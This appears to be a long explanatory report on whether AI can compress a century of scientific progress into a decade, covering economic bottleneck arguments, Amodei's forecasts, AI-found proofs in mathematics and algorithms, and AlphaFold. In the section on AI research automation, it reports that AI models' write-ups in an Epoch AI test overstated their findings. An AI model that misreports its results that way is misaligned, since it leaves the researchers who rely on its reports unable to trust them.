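Scientific institutions can also slow progress by rewarding the wrong kind of work. In *Could AI slow science?* (July 2025), the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor describe a "production-progress paradox". Scientists published about 500 times as many papers a year in 2015 as in 1900, but no available measure shows progress speeding up to match. Researchers who compared Nobel-winning discoveries from different decades rated the older ones about as highly as the newer ones. In 1970, 90% of the work that won Nobel prizes had appeared within the previous 20 years. By 2015 the figure was 50%, which could mean that great discoveries have become rarer or that committees take longer to recognise them.

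Narayanan and Kapoor think the flood of papers may be part of the cause. When researchers have too much to read, they stick to work that is already well known. Universities reward long lists of publications, so a cautious project that yields several papers is better for a career than a risky one that might yield a single breakthrough. AI makes papers easier to write and could worsen both problems. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this use of AI to adding lanes to a motorway when the delay is at a toll booth. In a 2024 remark that Willison reproduces on his weblog, the AI researcher François Chollet said that using language models to write a hundred times as many papers would slow science down. According to *AI in scientific publishing* (2026), an article in the journal Science, the need for people to check AI-generated papers is already making publishing slower and more expensive.

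Errors are another worry. Narayanan and Kapoor report that mistakes in the use of machine learning had affected more than 600 papers in 30 fields before generative AI arrived. None of the more than 400 papers on diagnosing COVID-19 with AI produced a tool that doctors could use. AI might also prolong the use of bad theories by making them predict well. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the universe predicted the planets' positions accurately by repeatedly adding small circles called epicycles to the orbits. Similarly, a model trained on ten million planetary orbits learned to predict them without learning the law of gravity.

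Whether more AI effort would speed up science depends on why progress per researcher has fallen. MacAskill and Moorhouse attribute the fall to ideas getting harder to find, in which case enough AI effort can overcome it. Narayanan and Kapoor think that explains at most part of the slowdown within fields, since new fields keep opening up with easy discoveries in them. If overproduction is the main cause, adding effort could make the slowdown worse.

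A commenter on the essay's Effective Altruism Forum repost objected that it concerns AI like the language models of July 2025, while company leaders are talking about very different future systems. This is a fair objection. People stick to famous papers because their reading time is limited, but an AI system that could read every paper in a field would not have to. A company developing a drug or a reactor also has a reason to care whether its results are correct, since it has to sell something that works. The essay's argument is strongest for AI that helps academics do more of what they already do.

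### A narrower range of topics

*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, Nature, 2026) looked for such effects in 41.3 million papers in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology, published between 1980 and 2025. The researchers used a language model to identify, from titles and abstracts, which papers used AI, and human experts checked a sample. The model identified about 311,000 papers, or 0.75% of the total.

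Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations. Junior researchers who used it became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues represented each paper as a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They then measured the distance from the centre of each batch of papers to its most distant paper. By this measure, AI papers covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics than other papers. Papers that cited the same AI work were 22% less likely to cite one another. AI research seemed to concentrate where data were already plentiful, while a topic's popularity and funding priority explained almost none of this pattern.

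A loss of about 5% in breadth seems small next to a threefold gain in output, unless output is a poor measure of progress, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue. The measurement compares AI papers with other papers, so it does not show that science as a whole has narrowed. The study also cannot establish cause, because ambitious scientists may adopt AI sooner, although the advantage persisted among scientists with similar early careers. Most of the data predate generative AI, but the first results since then look similar. Hao and colleagues conclude that AI should help scientists gather new kinds of data as well as analyse existing data.

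### Whether intelligence has diminishing returns

Chollet makes a more general argument that would apply even to fields that need no laboratories. In *The Singularity is not coming* he claims that scientific progress is linear, although the number of scientists has grown exponentially and each generation builds on the last. He expects an AI that improved itself to stagnate in the same way. A later essay, which Crivello quotes in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, adds that fixing one part of a system soon exposes another as the bottleneck. On this view, civilisation is already a self-improving intelligence and its progress is roughly steady.

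Computer chess seems to support him, but whether its progress looks linear depends on the scale. A blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) shows that the ratings of chess programs rose in a nearly straight line for more than 30 years, while computing power and algorithms improved exponentially. The rating scale is logarithmic, so a steady rise in ratings is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. A 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time, or odds of 1.8 to 1, and a 1,000-point lead means odds of more than 300 to 1. Scientific progress has no agreed unit, so calling it linear partly reflects a choice of scale. Crivello, by contrast, concludes that civilisation has "already gone exponential".

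In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Eliezer Yudkowsky recasts the dispute as a question of how much a system's abilities grow with more resources and further improvement. Chollet accepts that AI could keep making linear progress if its computing power kept growing exponentially, and could do better if the growth were fast enough. If progress rises only with the logarithm of research effort, human effort growing at 4% a year produces steady progress, and AI effort growing fivefold a year produces steady progress about 40 times as fast. Such diminishing returns make a runaway explosion on fixed hardware less likely, but they still allow a century of progress in a decade while the hardware keeps growing.

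### Whether AI can multiply experiments too

The bottleneck argument is therefore the more serious one, but its weak point is the assumption that experimental capacity stays roughly fixed. In the formula with ρ at −1 and equal weights, unlimited thinking doubles output. If laboratories then expanded fivefold, output would be ten times the original, enough for a century of progress in a decade. Research and development takes about 3% of the economy, so even without cheaper equipment, a fivefold expansion would cost around 15% of the economy. That would be enormous, but countries could afford it if the results were good enough. Narayanan and Kapoor note that research spending by the seven largest funders rose fourfold between 2000 and 2021.

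Automation could make expansion cheaper. In self-driving laboratories, AI chooses the experiments and robots carry them out, so each scientist can oversee more experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect an "industrial explosion", in which AI and robots build more factories and robots without human labour. If laboratory capacity doubled every year as a result, it would grow 1,000-fold in a decade. With thinking growing at least as fast, output would also grow at least 1,000-fold, whatever the value of ρ. But people would have to build the first robot factories at the usual speed, and nobody has yet shown laboratory capacity coming close to doubling every year.

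More laboratories let scientists run more experiments at once, but each experiment takes as long as before. Suppose a team wants to find the best of a million materials. In each round of tests, which takes a year, the team divides the remaining materials into equal groups and learns which group contains the best one. With ten groups per round, the search takes six years. With 1,000 groups it takes two, and with a million it takes one. Increasing capacity a hundredfold, from ten groups to 1,000, makes the search only three times as fast, and no increase can bring it below a year.

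AI research is a partial exception. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* notes that better algorithms have made AI experiments and training runs more efficient, so the experiments could keep getting faster as research advances. Chemists and biologists can sometimes speed up their experiments too by finding a quicker test, such as one for a blood marker that changes years before a disease appears. But they first have to confirm that the marker predicts the disease, which may mean following patients for years.

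Robots can't supply the volunteers for a clinical trial either, or decide what evidence a regulator should require. Governments can change those requirements, and might do so quickly if AI produced thousands of promising drugs. A shorter review would save time without any new technology, but it wouldn't reveal a side effect that takes five years to develop.

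## The case for fast progress in some fields and slow progress in others

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, thinks optimists and sceptics are each right about some kinds of work. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he argues that superior intelligence would not transform the world within days, because even geniuses would have to build hardware and wait for experiments to finish. He also rejects the view that data and social obstacles already limit progress so tightly that more intelligence would add very little. He says he can think of hundreds of problems that a large group of very clever people would solve much faster.

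Amodei's own approach uses the economic idea of marginal returns, the extra output from one more unit of an input. An air force that is short of planes gains little from more pilots. For any task, he suggests asking how much being smarter would help, and how soon. He expects the answer to differ between tasks, whereas the complements formula uses a single exponent for a whole field or economy.

His forecasts begin with the arrival of what he calls powerful AI. It would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, and it could work alone for weeks and direct laboratory equipment or people through a computer. A company could run millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He sums this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

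### Five limits on intelligence

Amodei lists five factors that would limit even this country of geniuses. One is the speed of the outside world. Cells grow at their own pace however good the scientist is, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Developing a cure for cancer may therefore take a minimum time that more intelligence can't reduce.

A lack of data can also slow a field's progress. Particle physicists have plenty of competing theories but too few measurements to choose between them. Amodei doubts that superintelligent physicists would do much better, unless they found a way to build a bigger accelerator sooner.

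Some systems are also too complex to predict. When three bodies move under one another's gravity, a tiny error in measuring their starting positions usually grows exponentially. In a system where errors double every day, measurements a thousand times more precise extend a forecast by only ten days.

Human constraints include laws, habits and the behaviour of governments. Nuclear power and supersonic flight both work, but regulation and what Amodei considers misplaced fears have greatly reduced their use. He assumes that well-behaved AI would respect such constraints, including legal requirements for clinical trials.

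The last factor is physical law, which sets limits that no technology can exceed. Nothing travels faster than light, and erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. But current technology can be far from these limits. Today's AI chips use many millions of times that minimum energy for each operation.

Over a longer period, Amodei expects intelligence to get around many of its limits, though never the laws of physics. Biologists might learn from cells in a dish what they now learn from live animals, and physicists could build a new accelerator to collect the data they lack. Niko McCarty's *Levers for Biological Progress*, a response to Amodei's essay, gives a small example of speeding up experiments by switching to a faster-growing organism. Biologists often copy DNA by growing it inside *E. coli*, a bacterium that divides about every 20 minutes.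 Another bacterium, *Vibrio natriegens*, divides every 9.4 minutes. Ten doublings, enough for a thousandfold increase, would take it about an hour and a half instead of more than three hours.

In economic terms, Amodei predicts that thinking and experiments start as complements and become closer to substitutes later. Sceptics could accept this and still expect the change to take most of a century.

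### Why biology could move fast

Amodei, who began his career as a biologist, makes his most detailed forecast about biology. He expects powerful AI to deliver 50 to 100 years of biological and medical progress in 5 to 10 years, which he calls the "compressed 21st century". He means AI that does nearly everything biologists do, including inventing methods, directing experiments and analysing data.

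His argument starts from the claim that about one major discovery a year accounts for more than half of all progress in biology. Most of these discoveries are broadly useful tools for measuring or altering living things. CRISPR, for example, lets biologists edit genes in living organisms, and mRNA technology lets them design new vaccines quickly. Amodei thinks that many more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, for four reasons:

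- A small number of people make them, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill more than luck.
- Many could have come years earlier. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that they could use it for general gene editing.
- Successful projects often had little money or began as afterthoughts.
- Most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so researchers could pursue many at once.

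These clues are reasonable, but most come from looking back at successes. Many clever researchers with small budgets discovered nothing important, and scientists who succeed repeatedly may also have better laboratories.

The tenfold figure also assumes that the rest of biology speeds up along with major discoveries. If those discoveries account for half of progress and come ten times as often, while everything else continues at its old pace, biology moves 5.5 times as fast. A decade then brings 55 years of progress, near the bottom of Amodei's range. Progress reaches 100 years only if the other half speeds up tenfold too. Amodei assumes it largely will, because he thinks the rest of biology and medicine mostly follows from these discoveries.

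He is very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one year but open to 1,000 years in 5 to 10, although both mean progress at least 100 times as fast as usual. A fixed delay explains the difference. If every new instrument or animal experiment needs two years of building and revision before it gives useful results, even a million parallel projects will have produced nothing after one year, but eight years' worth of results after ten.

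Clinical trials are an obvious source of delay. Amodei argues that they are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to detect any benefit. By the usual statistical standards, a trial needs about 1,600 patients in each group to detect a rise in the recovery rate from 50% to 55%. If the drug raises the rate to 90%, about 20 in each group are enough. Amodei says regulators approved mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 in nine months, and he thinks about two months would have been enough. He thinks his forecast could still hold if each drug took roughly a year.

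Small trials, however, can miss rare side effects. To have a 95% chance of seeing even one case of a side effect that affects one patient in 1,000, researchers need about 3,000 patients. The COVID-19 vaccines were unusually quick to test because the virus was infecting so many people. A drug to prevent a disease that develops over decades takes longer to test, unless researchers find an early sign that reliably predicts the disease.

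Amodei's list of what the compressed century might bring includes prevention or treatment of nearly all infectious diseases, prevention of Alzheimer's, and a doubling of the human lifespan to about 150 years. He also thinks cancer cases and deaths could fall by 95% or more, and notes that cancer death rates have been dropping by about 2% a year. At that rate they would fall by 87% in a century and take nearly 150 years to fall by 95%, so his cancer forecast is somewhat more ambitious than a compressed century implies. He admits that he used no rigorous method to make the list.

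### Where he expects less

Amodei thinks mind uploading, which would recreate a particular person's brain in software, is almost certainly possible in principle. But he expects technical and social obstacles to keep it out of reach for the first 5 to 10 years of powerful AI. He mentions robotics, manufacturing and energy only as further uses of AI, and gives no forecast for space elevators or nanorobots. His essay therefore supports optimism mainly about medical science-fiction technologies.

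He expects some problems to remain even within medicine. Existing damage from Alzheimer's may be very hard to reverse, and some rare cancers may persist. Even if scientists found a way to double the human lifespan, they might not know within the decade that it had worked.

He is less confident about economic growth than about inventions, because human constraints and complexity affect growth more. He guesses that perhaps half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years. He describes growth of 20% a year in developing economies as a "dream scenario" that won't happen by default. He sees no strong reason to think AI will favour peace or democracy, since it can help either side in a conflict.

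### Criticism from both sides

Critics who expect faster change say that Amodei barely considers machines far beyond human ability. His forecast describes a decade in which AI systems are somewhat smarter than the best scientists, much faster and very numerous. In a footnote, he accepts that powerful AI will probably build still more powerful AI, but he expects other limits to make this less important than people imagine. The critics reply that such systems could put more thought into a single problem than civilisation has ever put into any subject, and they doubt that anyone can confidently rule out their finding a way round slow experiments. They also ask why broadly useful tools should transform only biology. Capable robots could run experiments much faster than people, and so could molecular manufacturing, which means building objects by directly controlling the placement of molecules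 or atoms.

Amodei offers no calculation that rules this out. In another footnote, he says the pace he describes is "probably close to the limits of what society can absorb", so it is unclear how much of his forecast reflects what AI could do and how much reflects what people could tolerate. But the critics' examples rely on machines that engineers have yet to perfect or even build, and developing those machines would take many of the slow experiments they are supposed to speed up.

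McCarty takes the other side, arguing that many of biology's bottlenecks are "biophysical, rather than computational". Biologists can't reliably predict whether a plant gene placed in *E. coli* will produce a working protein, so they have to test it. They still don't know what hundreds of the bacterium's own genes do, although it is the most studied microbe. Copying a piece of DNA and inserting it into cells can take a week. The price of making DNA fell from about $20 a letter in 2000 to $0.10, but it has not fallen since 2020. Automation is difficult too. McCarty quotes Sam Rodriques, head of the research organisation FutureHouse, whose laboratory spent six months tracing one failure to a chemical leaking from a rubber gasket.

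On McCarty's view, talent can't produce many more tools like CRISPR until experiments have revealed more about how cells work. The history of CRISPR partly supports this. Biologists noticed its strange repeated sequences in 1987, but they didn't suspect an immune system until the mid-2000s, when they had sequenced the DNA of enough viruses to find matches. Cleverer researchers might have made faster progress after that, but biologists spent much of the 25-year delay collecting data.

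McCarty doesn't deny that AI will speed up biology. He wants faster and cheaper experiments partly because they would give AI better data to learn from. Amodei could answer that AI biologists would invent those experiments, so the two disagree mostly about whether the faster experiments or the AI biologists have to come first.

A discovery in September 2026 gives some support to predictions of both fast and slow progress. About 950 AI agents searched a huge DNA database and, mostly on their own, found an enzyme system resembling CRISPR. However, Anthropic's experts don't know what the system does, according to Bassi's *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (2026). Finding out will take laboratory work, and Reuters' *Anthropic Quietly Sets Up Biology Lab As It Ramps AI Drug Program* (2026) reports that the company now has its own biology laboratory.

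### What Amodei said in 2026

In January 2026, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that powerful AI might be one or two years away, though it could take much longer. In February, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the underlying technology had advanced as he expected, give or take a year or two.

By September, Amodei thought progress had become dangerously fast. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI. He called on companies to slow down so that safety work could keep up. In 2024 he had played down the effect of such self-improvement on science, but he now described it as already under way, which makes the critics' question about far more capable machines harder to set aside.

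Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei thought AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, but only if people applied it at every stage of biomedical research and development, according to 界面新闻's *Anthropic CEO：AI有望在未来10年内“治愈大多数疾病”* (2026). In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei notes that a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to pass through the American or European regulatory process. He expects a flood of AI-designed drugs to "jam or overload" the system unless governments reform it. He suggests that regulators prepare now to accept AI predictions in place of some animal tests, and simulated comparison groups in place of some trial participants.

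Amodei made his boldest statement in November, in a video for investors before Anthropic's IPO. He said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade. Medical experts replied that there is no chance of complete cures for cancer and Alzheimer's by then because trials take so long, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer* (2026).

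Amodei's claim goes well beyond his 2024 essay. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026) points out that the essay's timeline depended on powerful AI arriving and that its goals differed across the four conditions. For heart disease, for example, it predicted only better treatment. The newer deadline, less than a decade from November 2026, falls in 2036 at the latest, regardless of when powerful AI arrives. At today's regulatory pace, a drug would have to enter the approval process by about 2029 to meet it. Amodei's forecast therefore depends on governments changing that process as well as on AI finding the drugs. He also had a financial reason to sound confident.

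### The points in dispute

MacAskill and Moorhouse, the economists who stress bottlenecks, and Amodei could all agree that AI will do an enormous amount of scientific thinking. They disagree about how far that thinking can replace experiments, and Amodei thinks this depends on the field and the time allowed. Progress also depends on what each technology still lacks. A drug may need one good molecule and a successful trial, while a space elevator needs new materials and construction on a vast scale. Once a design works, people still have to build it and choose to use it. Optimists expect robots and competition to shorten that stage, while sceptics expect factories, regulators and customers to keep it slow. It is also unclear whether anyone can foresee the outcome. Amodei calls his forecasts guesses, and the results of the economic models vary widely with quantities that nobody has measured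 well.

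## What AI has achieved in mathematics, algorithms and AI research

Research in mathematics and the theory of algorithms needs no laboratories, volunteers or building permits, so if faster thinking can bring a century of progress in a decade anywhere, it should do so there. There is some sign that it has. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts solving 372 major open problems. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in *Open No More* (2026) that the release could amount to more progress in theoretical computer science than the previous three decades combined. AI research also takes place on computers, but the evidence that it has sped up is much weaker.

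### Why proof suits AI

An AI system working on an open problem usually runs in a loop, in which it proposes many approaches, tries them, checks the results, and uses what went wrong to choose the next round of approaches. In one recent project, all 650 ideas from the first round failed. The system produced 31 million tokens, and only a small fraction of them went into writing the final 35-page paper.

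The loop's results are only as reliable as its check. Suppose one attempt in a thousand is right. The chance of at least one success is then 63% after 1,000 independent attempts (1 − 0.999^1000) and more than 99% after 5,000. But the check still has to separate the successes from the failures. If it wrongly passes 1% of the bad attempts, about ten wrong answers get through for every right one, and running more attempts doesn't improve that ratio. With a check that never passes a bad attempt, every answer that gets through is right, and more computing power produces more right answers.

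Mathematics has a check that is nearly as good. A person or an AI system writes out every step of a proof in the language Lean, and a program called a kernel tests whether each step follows from the earlier ones. Experts can take years to evaluate a new proof by reading it, as Anthropic notes in its account of using AI to put Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean.

Lean confirms only that a proof establishes the statement as written, so people still have to check that the statement means what they think it means. Writing out every step can also be laborious. Fortnow's *Complexity and Lean* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, describes a step so obvious that he once left it out of a written proof. The step says that a computer can quickly carry out a few simple operations in combination. Proving this in Lean, for a formal model of a computer, is very complicated. After Fortnow drafted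 the post, OpenAI released a Lean proof of a result he had given as an example of the difficulty, and he added that readers might as well ignore what he had written.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, limits how unevenly the prime numbers can be spread. A standard formula estimates how many primes lie below a number *x*. If the hypothesis is true, the estimate is within √*x* × ln *x* / (8π) of the real count for every *x* above about 2,700. There are about 38 billion primes below a trillion, for example, and the estimate would be off by at most 1.1 million.

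On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, the company's AI. Alpöge steered the work towards a simpler setting in which two ideas fitted together, and Claude then did much of the work of extending them to the real problem. The earliest ideas in the proof date from the beginning of October, so the project took about six weeks. Anthropic says that in August Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis but had found a smaller new result.

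The proof consisted of 175,187 Lean files with about 17 million lines, far more than anyone could read. Mathematicians nevertheless accepted it within a day. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, logged the checks as they finished, and one independently written kernel got through the entire proof in under 28 minutes. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) then gave four reasons for full confidence:

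- Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which was in Lean's standard library before Alpöge's proof appeared.
- Dozens of people had compiled the files without errors.
- Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved was the same as the statement in the library.
- Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of them come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false one.

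Understanding the proof is taking longer, which shows that people can now be certain of a theorem well before anyone can explain why it is true. Rubinstein (2026) is writing a guide, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, with the help of three AI systems. By 22 November it was 265 pages long, but its main inequality still depended on thirteen assumptions that the guide didn't prove. Three days later, a shortened Lean version of the proof appeared, with 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Even Alpöge hadn't mastered all the mathematics in the proof when he released it.

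### Algorithms and cryptography

A month earlier, OpenAI and Anthropic had each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle with *n* true-or-false variables and a list of conditions that each involve three of them. The task is to find out whether any setting of the variables meets every condition. Trying all the settings takes about 2^*n* steps. The hypothesis was that any method, however clever, needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps for some fixed *c* above zero.

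Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that OpenAI's algorithm replaces the fixed *c* with roughly log log *n* / √(log *n*), which shrinks towards zero as the puzzle grows. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm for the company's version on 16 October with no human input, using 14 million tokens of output, about as much text as a hundred novels. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. Both companies formalised their results in Lean. Within two days of OpenAI's announcement on 26 October, two computer scientists had posted simpler proofs of their own.

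OpenAI described its manuscripts as "raw research data" in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* and said it had asked outside experts to organise groups to make sense of them. Much of the human work on these results began after the discovery.

On 24 November OpenAI released an algorithm that settled an old question about linear programming, the mathematics of finding the best plan when every cost and constraint is a simple sum. Airlines use linear programming to assign crews, and refineries use it to blend fuels. Methods known since 1979 always finish in a reasonable time, but the number of arithmetic steps they take can grow with the number of digits in the data. The number of steps in the new algorithm, which theorists call strongly polynomial, depends only on the number of variables and constraints.

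The same release disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which concerns the simplex method, a popular way of solving such problems. The method moves from corner to corner along the edges of a many-sided shape, and the conjecture was that a fairly short route always exists. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, recalls running an open online collaboration on that question in 2010 and another, on a different problem, in 2015 and 2016. Neither collaboration solved its problem, but OpenAI's papers resolved both on the same day.

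Anthropic's results of 30 November concern lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Finding the shortest step between two points of such a grid is so hard that cryptographers have based new codes on it that are meant to withstand quantum computers. To keep the codes small and fast, they often use grids with extra structure. An internal Claude model found a quantum algorithm that solves certain structured-lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size but much more slowly than an exponential. For a problem of size *n* = 1,000, the exponential 2^*n* is about 10^301, while *n*^(log₂ *n*), a typical quasi-polynomial, is about 10^30.

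Three of Anthropic's four papers support the security of other lattice systems, according to The Record's *AI "encryption-breaking" discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026). The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, concluded in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack does not break the American standards, though the panel expects the attack to improve.

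### What stayed open

The models also failed often, which a list of famous results doesn't show. Fortnow notes that OpenAI's October release solved under 10% of the problems the company had tried, so the company must have had more than 3,300 failures alongside its 372 successes. That success rate is still extraordinary for problems that had defeated specialists.

P versus NP is the most important problem still open. It asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) uses the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. A computer can check a proposed group almost instantly by looking up its 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is much faster than trying every possible one. Fortnow doesn't expect AI to solve P versus NP soon,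 because he thinks the solution needs techniques that AI won't invent by itself. Scott Aaronson, another complexity theorist, disagrees. He wrote in a blog post on 25 November 2026 that he felt for the first time that a proof was "not far".

The search for unusual elliptic curves shows in more detail what AI finds difficult. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as *y*² = *x*³ + *ax* + *b*. A simple rule generates new solutions in fractions from a few known ones. The curve's rank is the largest number of independent solutions of this kind, counting only those that can each generate infinitely many others. The record rank rose from 28 in 2006 to 29 in 2024. Searches with AI raised it to 32 between August and November 2026, as Quanta Magazine reported in *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026). But those searches used a technique that the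 mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006, and nobody knows whether ranks can grow without limit. AI was much better at applying the old idea than at finding the new one that this larger question seems to need. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which combined ideas in a new way, is a good reason not to generalize from this case.

### What the results change in practice

None of these results gives engineers a new device, and some add only knowledge. The Riemann proof, for instance, guarantees that a fast test for prime numbers from 1976 never makes a mistake. But software that creates encryption keys already uses a randomised version of the test, which can make the risk of error as small as anyone likes. OpenAI's September solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, discussed in Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), answers a deep question about the equations of fluid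 flow, but aircraft designers had already worked with approximate solutions for decades.

The 3-SAT algorithm's advantage appears only on absurdly large puzzles, although it sounds more useful because engineers solve puzzles of this kind to find errors in chip designs. If log log *n* / √(log *n*) were the whole exponent, the algorithm would need 2^256 variables to halve the exponent, nearly as many as there are atoms in the observable universe. The real threshold is far higher. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from the paper's own settings that the algorithm tries every possibility on any puzzle with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) predicts that no version will ever beat the solvers engineers already use.

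Its indirect effects could be larger. Theorists had used the hypothesis and a stronger version of it to argue that many other problems had no faster algorithms. One of these problems is computing edit distance, the smallest number of changes that turn one string of letters into another, which biologists use to compare DNA. The usual method takes about a trillion steps for two strings of a million letters. In 2015, Backurs and Indyk showed that no method could do substantially better if the stronger hypothesis was true. That hypothesis is false, so a faster method may exist, but no one has found one.

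Linear programming matters to far more businesses, but commercial software usually stores numbers with about 16 digits, so it may gain little from an algorithm that copes equally well with 16,000. The disproof of the Hirsch conjecture has even less direct use. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Huiberts puts the smallest counterexample at 10^(10^19) dimensions and points out that real programs don't follow the edges exactly. They slightly alter the data as they go, and Huiberts and her colleagues had already proved that one such trick makes the simplex method fast. The new result shows that the trick improves on the textbook version.

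Two results are closer to having practical effects. The attack on structured lattices needs a large quantum computer, which nobody has built, but if the attack improves, companies may have to replace codes they have only just begun to install. OpenAI's October release also included a way of multiplying two *n* × *n* tables of numbers in about *n*^2.25 steps, down from a previous record of about *n*^2.37. Computers running AI or simulating materials spend much of their time on such multiplications. Earlier record-setting methods saved time only on tables too large for any computer to handle, so the new method will be useful only if it saves time on smaller ones.

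Mathematical results sometimes become useful long after they are proved. Euler published a theorem about remainders in 1763, and it had little practical use until 1977, when three computer scientists based the RSA encryption system on it. AI might shorten such delays by searching for uses as well as proofs. But Fortnow writes that machine learning and existing solvers already handle most of the real-world problems that once seemed to need a proof of P = NP, and that he is running out of examples that still do, apart from code-breaking. If he is right, better algorithms will advance technology less than their reputation suggests.

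### Whether AI speeds up AI research

Forecasts of the fastest progress depend on AI speeding up the research that produces better AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse's aggressive scenario relies on this, but their conservative one doesn't. AI research is harder to automate than mathematical proof because its results are harder to verify. A computer can run an experiment and report a score, but training a model takes time and money, scores vary by chance, and a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one.

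Epoch AI tested the assumption directly in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked two AI models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. If the human method had raised a score from 50 to 60, the models' methods would have raised it to 51.5 and 50.2. The models' write-ups also overstated their findings, whereas a Lean kernel would have rejected a proof that did not establish its claim.

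The comparison was demanding because the human method was a known success, and most ideas that people try also fail. It also covered only one task. Two newer models did better, though neither fully solved it. Both had already been exposed to the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of whether they could have invented it.

In an earlier study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions whose human answers were still unpublished. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally studied the questions rejected both results. Two questions are a small sample, and these researchers may have favoured their own approach. Still, the outcome fits Epoch AI's test. Agents could write the code and run the experiments, but had trouble finding a good idea or recognising a bad result.

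Evidence from inside the companies is mixed. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reported in October that AI wrote most of its production code but had not significantly sped up its overall progress. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that the laboratory's internal index of AI ability had risen at a steady rate. The company credited its latest model's above-trend score to more computing power and investment. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. If those changes took as long as before and the other 12% took no time, coding would be only 1.14 times as fast. AI presumably saves time on the 88% too, but coding is just one part of the research.

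Koray Kavukcuoglu, who heads the laboratory, gave a different account in an interview published on 29 November. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. Anthropic's Amodei had said something similar about the AI field as a whole in September. The October report deserves more weight because it rests on measurements, whereas both men lead companies that sell AI. But conditions may have changed in the weeks between the report and the interview, and a steady index doesn't prove that AI contributed nothing. If ideas are getting harder to find, AI may have helped keep the pace steady.

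## What AI has achieved in biology, medicine and materials

Researchers in biology, medicine and materials science have to test their ideas physically, by growing cells, treating patients or heating powders. Progress in these experiment-limited fields is limited mainly by the speed of such tests, so they show how far better reasoning can make up for slow experiments. AI has made the search for promising proteins, drugs and crystals much faster. Testing has sped up mainly where a robot can finish a test within minutes or hours, and clinical trials have not sped up at all.

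### AlphaFold and the data behind it

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does and which drugs can attach to it. Biologists usually measure the shape by growing the protein into a crystal and firing X-rays through it, or by freezing it and imaging it with an electron microscope. One structure could take months or years of costly work, according to NBER's *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation*. Since 1971 biologists have collected their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank.

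Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on about 170,000 of these structures. To predict a new one, the system first gathers related proteins from other species. If two distant parts of the chain tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein, since a change in only one would spoil the fit. A neural network combines these clues with patterns from the measured structures to predict each atom's position and estimate how reliable that prediction is. A prediction takes minutes or hours. Kellogg Insight's *What happens when AI transforms a specialized field overnight* puts the number of predicted structures at 1,500 times what decades of laboratory work had produced.

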